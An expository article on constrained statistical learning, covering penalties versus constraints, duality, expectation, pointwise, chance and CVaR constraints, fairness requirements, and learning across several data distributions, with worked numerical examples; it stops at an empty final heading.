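# Expectation and pointwise constraints over several data distributions, and whether a learned predictor stays feasible when the distribution changes

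## Learning a predictor under requirements

Constrained statistical learning is the part of machine learning theory concerned with choosing a predictor from data when the predictor must do well on average and also meet explicit requirements, such as a ceiling on the error rate for one group of patients or a limit on how much a prediction may change when somebody tampers with the input. A requirement may be defined on different data from those used to define good performance. Much of the subject concerns whether a predictor that meets its requirements on the data at hand will still meet them on new data, especially data from a different source.

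### Learning from a sample

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) uses the example of a newcomer to an island who wants to tell from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will be tasty. Colour and softness are the features x, and tastiness is the label y. A predictor is a rule f that guesses the label from the features. A loss ℓ measures how bad the guess is on one papaya, for example 0 for right and 1 for wrong, or the squared difference where the label is a quantity. The papayas come from a data distribution D, a probability distribution over pairs (x, y) that the newcomer does not know. The average risk of f is its expected loss over D, which for the 0–1 loss is the probability of a wrong guess.

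The newcomer cannot compute the average risk because D is unknown, but can compute the sample average, which is the mean loss over the N papayas tasted so far. The obvious strategy of picking the predictor with the smallest sample average can fail badly because of overfitting. For example, a rule that memorises the tasted papayas and calls every other papaya tasteless has a sample average of zero, yet in the textbook's example it is wrong half the time. The standard protection is to choose a restricted hypothesis class H in advance, such as all rules that call a papaya tasty when its colour and softness fall inside some rectangle, or all the functions that one neural network can compute as its weights vary.

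Leslie Valiant's theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, from 1984, makes precise what success means here. In the general form that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David credit to Haussler (1992), a class H is PAC learnable if some algorithm, for every tolerance ε, every failure probability δ and every distribution D, needs only a finite number of independent examples to return a predictor f̂ with

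E[ℓ(f̂(x), y)] ≤ min over f in H of E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

E is the average over D. "Probably" refers to δ, because any sample may be unrepresentative, and "approximately" refers to ε. The number of examples may depend on ε, δ and H but not on D. The learned predictor is compared with the best predictor in the class, which may itself be poor.

The usual route to such a guarantee is uniform convergence: sample averages are close to true averages for all predictors in the class at once. As a formula, with probability at least 1 − δ,

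| E[ℓ(f(x), y)] − (1/N) Σₙ ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) | ≤ ζ(N, δ) for every f in H,

where ζ shrinks as N grows. The words "for every f" do the work. For a single predictor, fixed beforehand, the law of large numbers would be enough, but the learner chooses after seeing the sample and will tend to choose a predictor that the sample happens to flatter. Once the bound holds for all of H, the rest is short. The chosen predictor's true average exceeds its sample average by at most ζ; its sample average is no larger than that of the best predictor in the class; and that one exceeds the best predictor's true average by at most ζ. So the learner loses at most 2ζ.

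For a finite class and losses between 0 and 1, ζ can be √(ln(2|H|/δ) / 2N), where |H| is the number of predictors. With a thousand predictors and δ = 0.05, an error ζ of 0.05 takes 2,120 examples and an error of 0.025 takes 8,478. Halving the error takes about four times the data because ζ shrinks as 1/√N. The same rate holds, up to a logarithmic factor, for infinite classes with finite VC dimension (the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way).

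### Why a constraint and not a penalty

Statistics has used constraints since Neyman and Pearson's theory of hypothesis testing. For a test that decides which of two distributions produced an observation, they put a ceiling α on one error rate (type I) and minimised the other (type II). When both distributions are known, their lemma shows that the best test compares the ratio of the two probability densities with a threshold set by α. Rigollet and Tong (2011), in *Neyman-Pearson classification, convexity and stochastic constraints*, study the same problem for a classifier learned only from samples. Their motivating example is tumour diagnosis, where missing a malignant tumour is far worse than flagging a benign one. Ordinary classification error is the sum of the two error rates weighted by class frequency, so if one tumour in a hundred is malignant, a classifier that calls every tumour benign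 has an error of 1% even though it misses every cancer.

One could of course change the weights, and this is what most practitioners do. They add the requirement to the objective with a fixed weight w and minimise the sum,

average of ℓ₀ + w × average of ℓ₁.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this weighted approach is the wrong default for a requirement that nobody may trade away. They concede that it can work when the problem is convex, meaning roughly that the objective and the constraint are bowl-shaped and the set of candidates has no holes or dents. In that case a right weight exists, though nobody knows it beforehand. Problems with neural networks are not convex, so the right weight may not exist.

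Minimising a weighted sum of the objective and the requirement can miss the best feasible choice, whatever the weight. In one example, the task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x while keeping sin x ≤ ε, with ε = 0.5. The cosine falls and the sine rises as x grows, so the best feasible choice is x = π/6, where the objective is about 0.87. If one instead minimises cos x + w sin x, the minimum for any w below 1 is at x = π/2, where the sine is 1, twice the limit. For any w above 1 it is at x = 0, which is feasible but has the worst possible objective. The two ends tie at w = 1, so no weight gives a value near π/6. The same problem arises whenever the curve of the best attainable objective against the requirement level rises above a straight line joining two of its points. A fixed weight finds only points where a straight line touches the curve from below, so it misses the part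 above that joining line.

Even where a good weight exists, finding it can take many training runs, because the weight sets how the objective trades off against the requirement, not the level the requirement reaches. Ramirez and colleagues needed seven full training runs with different weights to bring a network down to half its parameters. In another test, where a classifier had to give class "0" an average probability of at least 70%, they tried twenty weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The average was 54% at a weight of 1 and at least 75% at the next weight up, and none of the twenty matched the 70% target. A method that adjusts the weight during training matched it for 15 of 20 step sizes, with 84% accuracy against 74% for the nearest fixed weight. They admit that a finer grid might well have found a usable weight, so the test is evidence that tuning is laborious, not that it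 must fail.

There is also a statistical objection, which matters more for what follows. PAC theory can guarantee that a learner nearly minimises the weighted sum, but not how the sum divides between objective and requirement. With w = 1, a total of 0.30 may be 0.25 of objective and 0.05 of requirement, or the reverse. This leaves open whether the predictor meets the requirement, and *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning* (Chamon and Ribeiro, 2020) gives that as a main reason for a separate theory of constrained learning. The requirement's limit also has no effect on which predictor minimises the sum, since including it only subtracts a constant from the penalty term.

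Penalties are still useful for soft preferences with no natural threshold, which they represent more accurately than constraints do, and Ramirez and colleagues agree. A predictor trained under a constraint may also still violate it on unseen data.

### The general problem

Chamon and Ribeiro put the requirements into one optimisation problem:

P★ = minimum over φ in H of E₀[ℓ₀(φ(x), y)]

subject to

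Eᵢ[ℓᵢ(φ(x), y)] ≤ cᵢ for i = 1, …, m,

ℓⱼ(φ(x), y) ≤ cⱼ for Dⱼ-almost every (x, y), for j = m+1, …, m+q.

The goal in the first line is to find the predictor φ in the hypothesis class H with the smallest average loss ℓ₀, and P★ is that smallest average. E₀ is the average over pairs (x, y) from D₀, the nominal distribution, which is usually the one that the training data represent.

The second line contains m expectation constraints. Each has its own loss ℓᵢ, requirement distribution Dᵢ and limit cᵢ, and requires the average of ℓᵢ over Dᵢ (written Eᵢ) to be at most cᵢ. The third line contains q pointwise constraints, which require the loss ℓⱼ to be at most cⱼ at almost every point of Dⱼ, meaning everywhere except on a set with probability zero under Dⱼ. Because these constraints don't average the loss, a good result on one case cannot make up for a bad result on another.

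A predictor is feasible if it satisfies every constraint. The set of feasible predictors, called the feasible set, may be empty. With m = q = 0, the problem is ordinary learning. With m = 1 and q = 0, it includes Neyman–Pearson classification, where D₀ is the distribution of one class and D₁ is the distribution of the other. In a robustness problem, D₀ might be a distribution of clean images and D₁ a distribution of images that an attacker has altered.

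All the distributions are unknown, so a learner solves the sample problem, which replaces each distribution with a finite sample. Sample means replace the averages, and the pointwise limits apply at each sampled point. The solution can only be nearly optimal and nearly feasible for the true problem. Chamon and Ribeiro call a class "PACC learnable" (the second C stands for "constrained") if enough data can bring the solution as close to optimal and feasible as desired.

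### Multipliers and the dual problem

Solving a constrained problem directly is hard for a neural network, since gradient descent lowers a loss but does not by itself respect a limit. The standard device is the Lagrangian, which looks like a penalised objective:

L = E₀[ℓ₀] + Σᵢ μᵢ (Eᵢ[ℓᵢ] − cᵢ) + Σⱼ Eⱼ[λⱼ(x, y) (ℓⱼ − cⱼ)].

The weights μᵢ and λⱼ are the multipliers, and none may be negative. An expectation constraint has a single number μᵢ, while a pointwise constraint has a function λⱼ with a value for each data point, or one number per example in the sample problem. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, stress that the multipliers are unknowns of the optimisation, whereas penalty weights are constants that someone chooses.

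For any fixed multipliers, the minimum of L over all predictors, feasible or not, is a lower bound on P★. This is because every difference in brackets is zero or negative for a feasible predictor, so L is at most the objective there, and including infeasible predictors can only lower the minimum. The dual problem is to choose the multipliers that make this bound as large as possible, and the duality gap is the difference between P★ and that largest bound. For convex problems, the gap is zero under strict feasibility (Slater's condition), which means that some candidate meets every constraint with room to spare. *Convex Optimization* by Boyd and Vandenberghe gives the standard treatment.

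For example, suppose the predictor outputs the same number θ for every input. The right answer is always 4 on D₀ and always 0 on D₁, and both losses are squared errors. The problem is to minimise (θ − 4)² subject to θ² ≤ 1. The unconstrained minimum is at θ = 4, but the constraint requires θ to lie between −1 and 1, so the best choice is θ = 1 and P★ = 9. The Lagrangian is (θ − 4)² + μ(θ² − 1), and for a given μ its minimum is at θ = 4/(1 + μ).

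| Multiplier μ | Minimising θ | Requirement θ² (limit 1) | Objective (θ − 4)² | Lower bound on P★ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 12.25 | 7 |

The bound is largest at μ = 3, where it equals P★, so the gap is zero and the minimising θ is the solution. The other rows show what would have happened with the penalty weight fixed at other values. If the weight is too small, the solution violates the limit, and if it is too large, performance is worse than the limit requires.

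The multiplier μ = 3 is the rate at which the best objective value falls as the limit loosens. Raising the limit from 1 to 1.1 should therefore lower the objective by about 3 × 0.1 = 0.3; the exact new optimum is 8.71, a fall of 0.29. A large multiplier means that the requirement worsens performance a lot, and a multiplier of zero means that relaxing the requirement slightly would gain nothing. If the limit had been 20, θ = 4 would have satisfied it and μ would be 0. A pointwise constraint has a multiplier λⱼ for each example, and the largest values mark the examples where the requirement is hardest to meet.

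Without convexity this can fail. In the sine and cosine problem with ε = 0.5, the lower bound for a multiplier μ is the smaller of 1 − 0.5μ (from x = 0) and 0.5μ (from x = π/2). The bound is largest at μ = 1, where it equals 0.5, leaving a gap of 0.37 to the true optimum of 0.87. The minimisers at that multiplier are x = 0, which is feasible but worse than the optimum, and x = π/2, which is infeasible. Ramirez and colleagues reached the optimum at x = π/6 by adjusting a multiplier step by step, but they had to damp its updates because the undamped method does not converge on this problem.

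The dual problem is still attractive because finding the best multipliers is a concave maximisation whether or not the original problem is convex, and the inner step is ordinary unconstrained training. For a neural network, though, only the lower bound is guaranteed without further assumptions, and Chamon and colleagues point out that it may not be tight.

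## Requirements on average and requirements almost everywhere

An expectation constraint and a pointwise constraint can impose very different requirements on a predictor, even with the same loss and limit. For one distribution D and one predictor φ, let Z be the loss ℓ(φ(x), y) on a pair (x, y) drawn from D. With limit c, the expectation constraint is E[Z] ≤ c and the pointwise constraint is P(Z ≤ c) = 1, where P is probability under D. The pointwise constraint implies the expectation constraint, because if the loss exceeds c with probability zero, its average is at most c. The converse is false, and Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Everywhere Learning* that an expectation constraint gives no guarantee on how often violations occur or how large they are.

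When the loss Z cannot be negative, an upper bound c on its average also limits how often large losses can occur. Markov's inequality gives P(Z ≥ t) ≤ c/t, so with c = 0.2 at most 20% of cases can have a loss of 1 or more, and at most 0.2% a loss of 100 or more. But almost every case can still exceed c by a small amount. For example, a loss of 0.201 on 99.5% of cases and 0 on the rest averages just under 0.2.

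Markov's bound no longer holds if the loss can be negative. Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, describe a common way of training chatbots, which maximises helpfulness while keeping the average of a safety cost below a limit. One cost model they use for evaluation gives harmless answers a negative cost. For example, nine harmless answers at −1 and one harmful answer at +8 would average −0.1, so the harmless answers would offset the harmful one.

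### What "almost everywhere" leaves out

The essential supremum of Z is the smallest number u for which P(Z > u) = 0. A pointwise constraint requires the essential supremum to be at most c. The ordinary supremum is the smallest number that the loss does not exceed at any point. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) note in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that the essential supremum is never larger than the ordinary supremum. It is smaller if, for example, x is uniform between 0 and 1 and the loss is 5 at exactly x = ½ and 0 elsewhere. The supremum is then 5, but the essential supremum is 0 because the chance of drawing exactly ½ is zero.

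The exception for sets of probability zero rarely matters at isolated points. If the loss is continuous, a violation at one point of the support (roughly, the region where D can produce data) extends to a small neighbourhood, which has positive probability. The constraint must then hold at every point of the support, including regions that D reaches once in a million draws.

The exception for sets of probability zero matters in practice outside the support of D. Suppose a hospital's data cover patients aged 18 to 90, and a model that recommends drug doses stays within a safety limit c almost everywhere. The model may still recommend any dose for a six-year-old, however low c is, because D gives such patients probability zero.

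### Chance constraints and CVaR

Operations researchers have worked since the late 1950s with a requirement that tolerates some violations. A chance constraint is

P(Z > c) ≤ α,

where the left side is the violation probability and α is the share of violations that the user will accept. Setting α = 0 gives the pointwise constraint. An equivalent form uses the value at risk, the smallest number s such that Z ≤ s with probability at least 1 − α. The chance constraint holds exactly when the value at risk is at most c.

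CVaR, or conditional value at risk, is the average loss over the worst share α of cases, and a CVaR constraint puts the limit c on that average. Jiang and Chen (2026), in *Tightening CVaR Approximations via Scenario-Wise Scaling for Chance-Constrained Programming*, use the standard formula

CVaR = minimum over β of { β + E[max(Z − β, 0)] / α }.

β is a candidate threshold between ordinary cases and bad ones. The value at risk is always a best choice of β, and the second term then adds the average excess over it, divided by α, the share of cases counted as worst. The CVaR equals the mean when α = 1 and rises to the essential supremum as α shrinks towards 0.

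Suppose a predictor has a loss of 0.1 on 90% of cases and 0.9 on the other 10%, and the limit is 0.2.

| Requirement | Quantity to check | Value | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average at most 0.2 | Mean loss | 0.18 | Yes |
| Chance constraint, α = 10% | Violation probability | 10% | Yes |
| Chance constraint, α = 5% | Violation probability | 10% | No |
| CVaR of the worst half at most 0.2 | Mean loss over the worst half | 0.26 | No |
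| CVaR of the worst tenth at most 0.2 | Mean loss over the worst tenth | 0.9 | No |
| Pointwise limit of 0.2 | Essential supremum | 0.9 | No |

The mean is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The worst half of the cases contains the whole minority, which is 10% of the data, and majority cases that make up another 40%, so its average is (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.26. The formula gives the same result, since with β = 0.1 the average excess is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and 0.1 + 0.08/0.5 = 0.26. For any α of at least 10%, the CVaR is 0.1 + 0.08/α, which is within the limit only when α is at least 80%.

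The average limit gives the minority almost no protection here. With the majority's loss at 0.1, the mean reaches 0.2 only when the minority's loss reaches 1.1. If the loss is an error rate, which cannot exceed 1, the predictor could be wrong on every minority case and still pass with a mean of 0.19. An average limit would have to be 0.02 to guarantee a minority loss of at most 0.2 whatever the majority's loss. The mean also depends on the 90:10 mix, so the same predictor could exceed the limit on data with a larger minority.

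A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation, regardless of its size. If the minority's loss rises from 0.9 to 90, the violation probability is still 10%, but the CVaR of the worst half rises from 0.26 to 18.08. Hounie and colleagues object to chance constraints because a requirement that holds "with high probability" permits arbitrarily large violations in the remaining cases.

A CVaR limit also guarantees the chance constraint with the same c and α. If more than a share α of cases exceeded c, the worst share α would consist entirely of such cases, and its average would exceed c. The second and fifth rows of the table show that the chance constraint does not guarantee the CVaR limit.

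People often use CVaR to approximate a chance constraint because it is much easier to optimise. Optimising under a chance constraint is NP-hard even when the constraint inside it is linear, so nobody expects an efficient method for every case. CVaR is convex whenever the loss is convex in the decision. Jiang and Chen report that CVaR is the tightest of the convex approximations that replace the zero-or-one count of violations with a convex upper bound.

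Even so, the CVaR constraint can reject good solutions. In the two-group example with α = 15%, the violation probability of 10% is acceptable. The margin, meaning the loss minus the limit, is −0.1 for the majority and +0.7 for the minority. The average margin over the worst 15% is (0.1 × 0.7 − 0.05 × 0.1)/0.15 = 0.43, which is above zero, so the CVaR constraint fails. Jiang and Chen multiply the margin in each scenario by its own positive factor, which cannot change whether that scenario is a violation. Multiplying the majority's margin by 14 brings the CVaR to exactly zero, which satisfies the constraint. For finitely many scenarios, they prove that suitable factors recover the best solution under the chance constraint, provided that the scenarios in which this solution has a negative margin have a total probability above 1 − α. Finding the best factors is again NP-hard.

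A chance constraint is an expectation constraint on another loss, which equals 1 when Z exceeds c and 0 otherwise. A pointwise constraint can also be written as an expectation constraint, E[max(Z − c, 0)] ≤ 0, but this average is never negative, so no predictor can be strictly feasible. This is one reason to treat pointwise constraints separately.

### Two requirements at once

Averages can hide more violations when there are several requirements. Suppose losses A and B each have a limit of 0.25. Loss A is 0 on one half of the data and 0.4 on the other half, while loss B is 0.4 on the first half and 0 on the second. Both averages are 0.2, so both expectation constraints hold, yet every case violates one of the two limits. Boero and colleagues give this possibility as a main reason for pointwise constraints.

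Chance constraints have a milder version of the problem. If ten requirements each have a violation probability of 5%, the probability that a case violates at least one of them can be as high as 50%. The usual remedy is a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of violating at least one requirement. Pointwise constraints on the same distribution don't need a joint version. Each can fail only on a set of probability zero, and the union of ten such sets also has probability zero, so all ten hold together almost everywhere.

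### The contrast with robust optimisation

Robust optimisation also requires a constraint to hold without exception, but over an uncertainty set that the user specifies. For example, an engineer picks a load x and wants (1 + ζ)x ≤ 10 for every measurement error ζ between −0.2 and 0.2. The worst error is 0.2, so x can be at most 8.33, however likely or unlikely that error is. *A Practical Guide to Robust Optimization* (Gorissen, Yanıkoğlu and den Hertog, 2015) explains that, in the basic theory, the decision-maker is responsible for violations only when the error lies inside the specified set.

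In a pointwise constraint, the support of D serves as the uncertainty set, but it is unknown. When the set is known, an engineer can solve the problem for a few scenarios, search the set for the scenario in which the solution most violates the constraint, add it to the list and solve again. Gorissen and colleagues recommend this "adversarial approach" when no simpler reformulation exists. A learner that has only a sample from D cannot search the support, and the sample may miss the worst case. Boero and colleagues therefore regard learnability from samples as the question that separates their problem from robust optimisation.

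The distinction is not perfectly sharp. In *Data-Driven Robust Optimization*, Bertsimas, Gupta and Kallus (2014) use statistical hypothesis tests to construct uncertainty sets from data and obtain probabilistic guarantees for finite samples. An advantage of building the set by hand is that the user can include cases missing from the data, such as the six-year-old patient.

### Which limit suits which harm

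The main argument for pointwise limits is that they protect rare cases without anyone having to identify those cases beforehand. If a hospital knew which tenth of its patients the model served badly, it could put a separate average limit on that group. Often nobody knows, or the data doesn't label the group, but a pointwise limit still covers it.

Pointwise limits also matter when an opponent can choose the cases, because the opponent can search for violations even if they are very rare. Robey and colleagues trained image classifiers to be right under most small random changes to an image rather than all of them. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, their classifier was right under at least 99% of such changes for 88.55% of test images, a higher share than any other method they tried. But when an attack searched for a harmful change, the classifier was right on only 0.71%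 of images, compared with 50.02% for the best classifier trained against attacks.

Robey and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for settings without an attacker, where they think worst-case training sacrifices too much accuracy for a few rare events. In a model problem with two Gaussian classes in d dimensions, they show that the accuracy lost by withstanding every change does not shrink as d grows, but that it shrinks like 1/√d if the predictor may fail on a fixed share of changes, however small.

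Noisy labels can also make a pointwise limit impossible to meet. Suppose the loss is the cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability that the predictor gave to the recorded label, and clerks mislabel 1% of tumour scans at random. Identical scans can then carry either label, and the limit has to hold for both. If the predictor gives "malignant" probability p, the two losses are −ln p and −ln(1 − p). The larger of them is smallest at p = ½, where both equal 0.69. No predictor can meet a pointwise limit below 0.69, and a predictor that exactly meets 0.69 must answer "50%" for every scan. An average limit of 0.1 can still be met, because a predictor that gives the true label a probability of 99% has an average loss of 0.056. This problem may not show up in the sample, because a large network can memorise the wrong labels and meet the strict limit at every sampled point if each scan appears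 only once.

Hounie and colleagues handle outliers and overly strict limits by letting the limit rise from c to c + u(x, y), where training chooses the allowance u together with the predictor and penalizes it. A quadratic penalty weighs disproportionately on large allowances. Boero and colleagues make the penalty proportional to the average allowance, which tends to concentrate the relaxation on a few points. The idea goes back to the soft-margin support vector machine of 1995, a classifier that may leave some training examples on the wrong side of its margin but is penalized for doing so. A mislabelled scan and a correctly labelled scan of a rare tumour can both be hard to fit, so training may relax the limit for the very cases that the pointwise limit was meant to protect.

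An average limit is right, as well as easier, when harm adds up across cases. If a clinic reads a thousand scans a day and has staff to recheck fifty false alarms, it needs false alarms on at most 5% of scans. The staff's workload doesn't depend on which healthy patients cause the alarms. A pointwise limit on the same zero-or-one loss would have to forbid false alarms altogether or allow any number of them. Limits on costs, energy use and pollution usually work the same way, because they are meant to control the total, which is the average times the number of cases.

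### Invariance and counterfactual fairness

In some problems, choosing between a pointwise and an average constraint changes what the requirement means. Let f(x) be a bank's estimate of the probability that an applicant will repay a loan, and let g(x) be the same application with the applicant's gender changed. Boero and colleagues write invariance as the pointwise constraint (f(g(x)) − f(x))² ≤ c. The average version limits the mean of this squared difference.

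Suppose changing an applicant's gender raises the estimate by 0.3 for 5% of applicants, lowers it by 0.3 for another 5%, and leaves it unchanged for the rest. The squared difference is 0.09 for 10% of applicants and zero for the others, so its mean is 0.009 and the average constraint holds with c = 0.01. The pointwise constraint allows no applicant's estimate to move by more than 0.1, and the model violates it for 10% of applicants.

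Chamon and Ribeiro compare predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. They relate the average form to the average causal effect of gender and the pointwise form to counterfactual fairness. The link to the average causal effect is loose because that effect averages signed differences. In the bank example, the gains and losses cancel, so the effect is exactly zero, while the mean squared difference is positive.

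The link to counterfactual fairness depends on what g changes. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for a person with given features, the distribution of its predictions would be the same had that person belonged to another group. This condition is causal, so everything that group membership influences has to change along with it. In their example, an insurer predicts accidents from car colour. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents than anyone else.

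In the simplest linear version, let A stand for race, U for aggressiveness and X = A + U for the preference for red cars. A predictor that uses X alone passes a test that alters only the race entry, because race is not one of its inputs. It is still unfair, because a person's X would have been different if their race had been different. The predictor X − A fails the same test but is counterfactually fair, because it equals U, which race does not affect. If g altered only the race entry, even a pointwise constraint with c = 0 would allow the unfair predictor and rule out the fair one.

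Constructing the right g requires a causal model, because one must infer U from what is known about the person, change A, and then recompute X. The *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) describes counterfactual fairness as a very strong notion and notes that Kusner and colleagues could test it only by assuming the full causal structure, including the unobserved variables. A larger sample from D would not remove the need for that assumption, because no sample contains the same person with a different race.

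*Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) notes that a counterfactually fair predictor, though fair to each individual in that sense, does not necessarily satisfy fairness at group level. A bank that also wants equal approval rates for men and women has to impose that as a separate requirement on the two groups' averages.

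## Requirements on several distributions at once

A bank that sets one limit for men and another for women uses two requirement distributions, each a part of the nominal distribution. Chamon and colleagues give such subgroups as a standard source of requirement distributions. The bank can sample each group by sorting the applications it already has, but a group that makes up 1% of 10,000 applications supplies only 100 examples. An average over 100 examples typically has ten times the error of an average over 10,000.

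A requirement distribution can also come from changing the inputs. In *Resilient Constrained Learning*, Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023) rotate, shift or rescale images of handwritten digits and limit the average loss on the worst version of each image. This requires no data beyond the nominal sample, as long as the changes preserve the labels, unlike a 180-degree rotation that makes a 6 look like a 9.

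In other cases somebody has to collect the data separately. In *Every Sample Counts*, Hounie and colleagues fine-tune a language model with harmful prompts from one distribution and benign prompts from another. The probability of a refusal must stay above a threshold on every harmful prompt and below another threshold on every benign prompt. Without the benign limit, a model that refuses everything would pass. (A distribution that nobody has sampled, such as next year's patients, needs other methods.)

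### Pooling, separate limits and the worst case

Write Rᵢ(f) for the average loss of predictor f over the requirement distribution Dᵢ. There are three common ways to use several such averages.

Pooling merges the distributions into one mixture with weights wᵢ that sum to 1, and the average loss over the mixture is Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(f). A pooled limit can allow high loss on a distribution with a small weight, just as an average limit can allow high loss on a minority. If 10% of the prompts in a pool are harmful, a chatbot that answers everything meets a pooled error limit of 10%, but with separate 10% limits on harmful and benign prompts, it would fail the limit on harmful ones.

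When pointwise constraints share a loss and a limit, imposing them on the mixture is equivalent to imposing them on every distribution with a positive weight. This is because a set has probability zero under the mixture exactly when it has probability zero under each of those distributions.

The worst-case form looks for the predictor that minimises the largest of the averages. Let

V = minimum over f in H of maxᵢ Rᵢ(f).

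If some predictor reaches this minimum, V ≤ c holds exactly when a single predictor can meet the limit c on every distribution. If V ≤ c, the predictor that reaches V has Rᵢ(f) ≤ V ≤ c for every i. Conversely, if some f has Rᵢ(f) ≤ c for every i, its largest average is at most c, so V ≤ c. For unequal limits, the same argument works with Rᵢ(f) − cᵢ in place of Rᵢ(f) and 0 in place of c.

So the worst-case form determines whether the requirements are compatible, but not which of the compatible predictors to use, and the three forms can lead to different ones. Suppose there are only three candidates and both limits are 0.2.

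| Predictor | Objective on D₀ | Loss on D₁ | Loss on D₂ | Loss on a 90:10 pool of D₁ and D₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| B | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.181 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.058 |

Minimising the pooled loss selects C, which has twice the permitted loss on D₂. Minimising the worst loss selects A, which has losses far below both limits but a higher objective value than B. Minimising the objective with a separate limit on each loss selects B.

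Separate limits also allow each requirement its own loss and its own limit. A hospital may accept missed tumours in 1% of cancer patients and false alarms in 10% of healthy ones, so minimising the larger of the two rates would not be meaningful. One could still solve a problem with separate limits through the worst-case form by adding the condition R₀(f) ≤ t, where R₀ is the objective, and searching for the smallest t at which all the conditions can hold together. If the objective lies between 0 and 1, halving the interval ten times locates that t to within 0.001, but each halving requires solving a training problem.

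The worst-case form has another weakness, even without a separate objective. If no predictor can get the loss on D₁ below 0.3, a loss of 0.3 on D₂ counts as no worse than a loss of zero. Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-distribution Learning*, propose minimising the worst loss, then the second worst, and so on. They prove that approximating this stricter goal can be as easy as approximating the worst-case one.

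### Learning from k distributions

Multi-distribution learning is the theory of the worst-case form. A learner can draw examples from k unknown distributions and must return a predictor f̂ with

maxᵢ Rᵢ(f̂) ≤ V + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

If the separate limits at c are compatible, such a learner meets each to within ε. The main question is how many examples this takes in total.

For a class of VC dimension d, learning one distribution to accuracy ε takes about d/ε² examples, leaving out constants and logarithms, so taking a full sample from each of k distributions takes about dk/ε². *On-Demand Sampling* (Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao, 2022) showed that, for finite classes, a learner needs far fewer examples if it chooses during training which distribution to sample next. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (Zhang, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) extended this result to classes of VC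 dimension d, proving that about (d + k)/ε² examples are enough, which matches the known lower bound up to logarithms. With d = 1,000, k = 100 and ε = 0.05, dk/ε² is 40 million and (d + k)/ε² is 440,000. These figures show how the number of examples grows, but they can't be used to estimate how many the published algorithm needs, because its constants alone contribute a factor of 40 million.

The algorithm is a game between a learner, who picks a predictor, and an adversary, who picks the weights of a mixture of the k distributions. The largest of the k losses equals their largest weighted average, because the adversary can put all the weight on the distribution with the largest loss. The weights start equal, and each round has two steps.

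1. The learner finds a predictor f_t with nearly the smallest loss on the current mixture, which is ordinary training on weighted data.
2. The adversary estimates the loss of f_t on each distribution, multiplies the weight of Dᵢ by exp(η × that loss), and rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

With η = 1, two equal weights with losses of 0.4 and 0.1 would become 0.57 and 0.43. The algorithm uses η = ε/100, so the weights change slowly. After a number of rounds proportional to log(k/δ)/ε², the algorithm returns one of the predictors f₁, …, f_T at random.

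The predictor that reaches V has a loss of at most V on every distribution, and therefore on any mixture of them, so the learner's f_t has a loss of at most about V on the mixture of round t. The adversary's update rule, Hedge, guarantees an average payoff over the rounds nearly as high as if the adversary had kept all the weight on any one distribution throughout. The average loss of f₁, …, f_T on each Dᵢ is therefore at most V plus two small errors. The adversary's weights behave like the multipliers of a constrained problem, except that they must sum to 1.

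The number of samples needed is a sum because the two players need different information. Finding a good predictor takes a number of samples that depends on d, because the estimates must be accurate for every predictor in the class at once, though only on one mixture of the distributions. Comparing the distributions requires data from all k, but that data is used only to evaluate a predictor the learner has already chosen, so the number of samples doesn't depend on d.

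The remaining difficulty is that the mixture changes from round to round. Drawing fresh training data every round would multiply the number of examples needed by the number of rounds, and an earlier method of this kind needed about d/ε⁴ + k/ε². Zhang and colleagues keep the old examples and draw from each distribution in proportion to the highest weight it has reached so far. This takes about (d + k)/ε² training examples times the sum of those k highest weights. The hard part of the proof shows that this sum grows only logarithmically, whereas it would reach k if every distribution in turn received all the weight.

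### A random predictor and a fixed one

When the losses are requirements, the random choice at the end can satisfy all of them on average but still select a predictor that violates one. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, give an example, described here with ten distributions. Distribution Dᵢ always produces the input xᵢ, whose correct label is always 1, and predictor fᵢ is wrong on xᵢ and right on the other nine inputs. Picking one of the ten predictors at random gives an expected error of 10% on every distribution, so ten limits of 0.1 all hold on average over the draw. But each predictor is wrong on every case from one distribution, so a company that draws once and deploys the result violates one of its ten limits with an error of 100%.

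A majority vote of the ten predictors gets every input right, but voting does not work in general. Zhang and colleagues prove that an algorithm which must return one fixed predictor from the class needs about dk/ε² examples on some problems, so the reduction in examples disappears. Larsen and colleagues show that finding a nearly best fixed predictor is computationally hard, even if it may come from outside the class and the learner knows the distributions. Their result assumes that BPP, the class of problems with efficient randomised algorithms, does not contain all of NP, as most complexity theorists believe. Their proof uses distributions that label the same input differently. When every input has the same label probabilities under all k distributions and the set of possible inputs is finite, they can efficiently convert the random predictor into a fixed one with roughly k/ε² further examples.

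### Rounds, labels and noise

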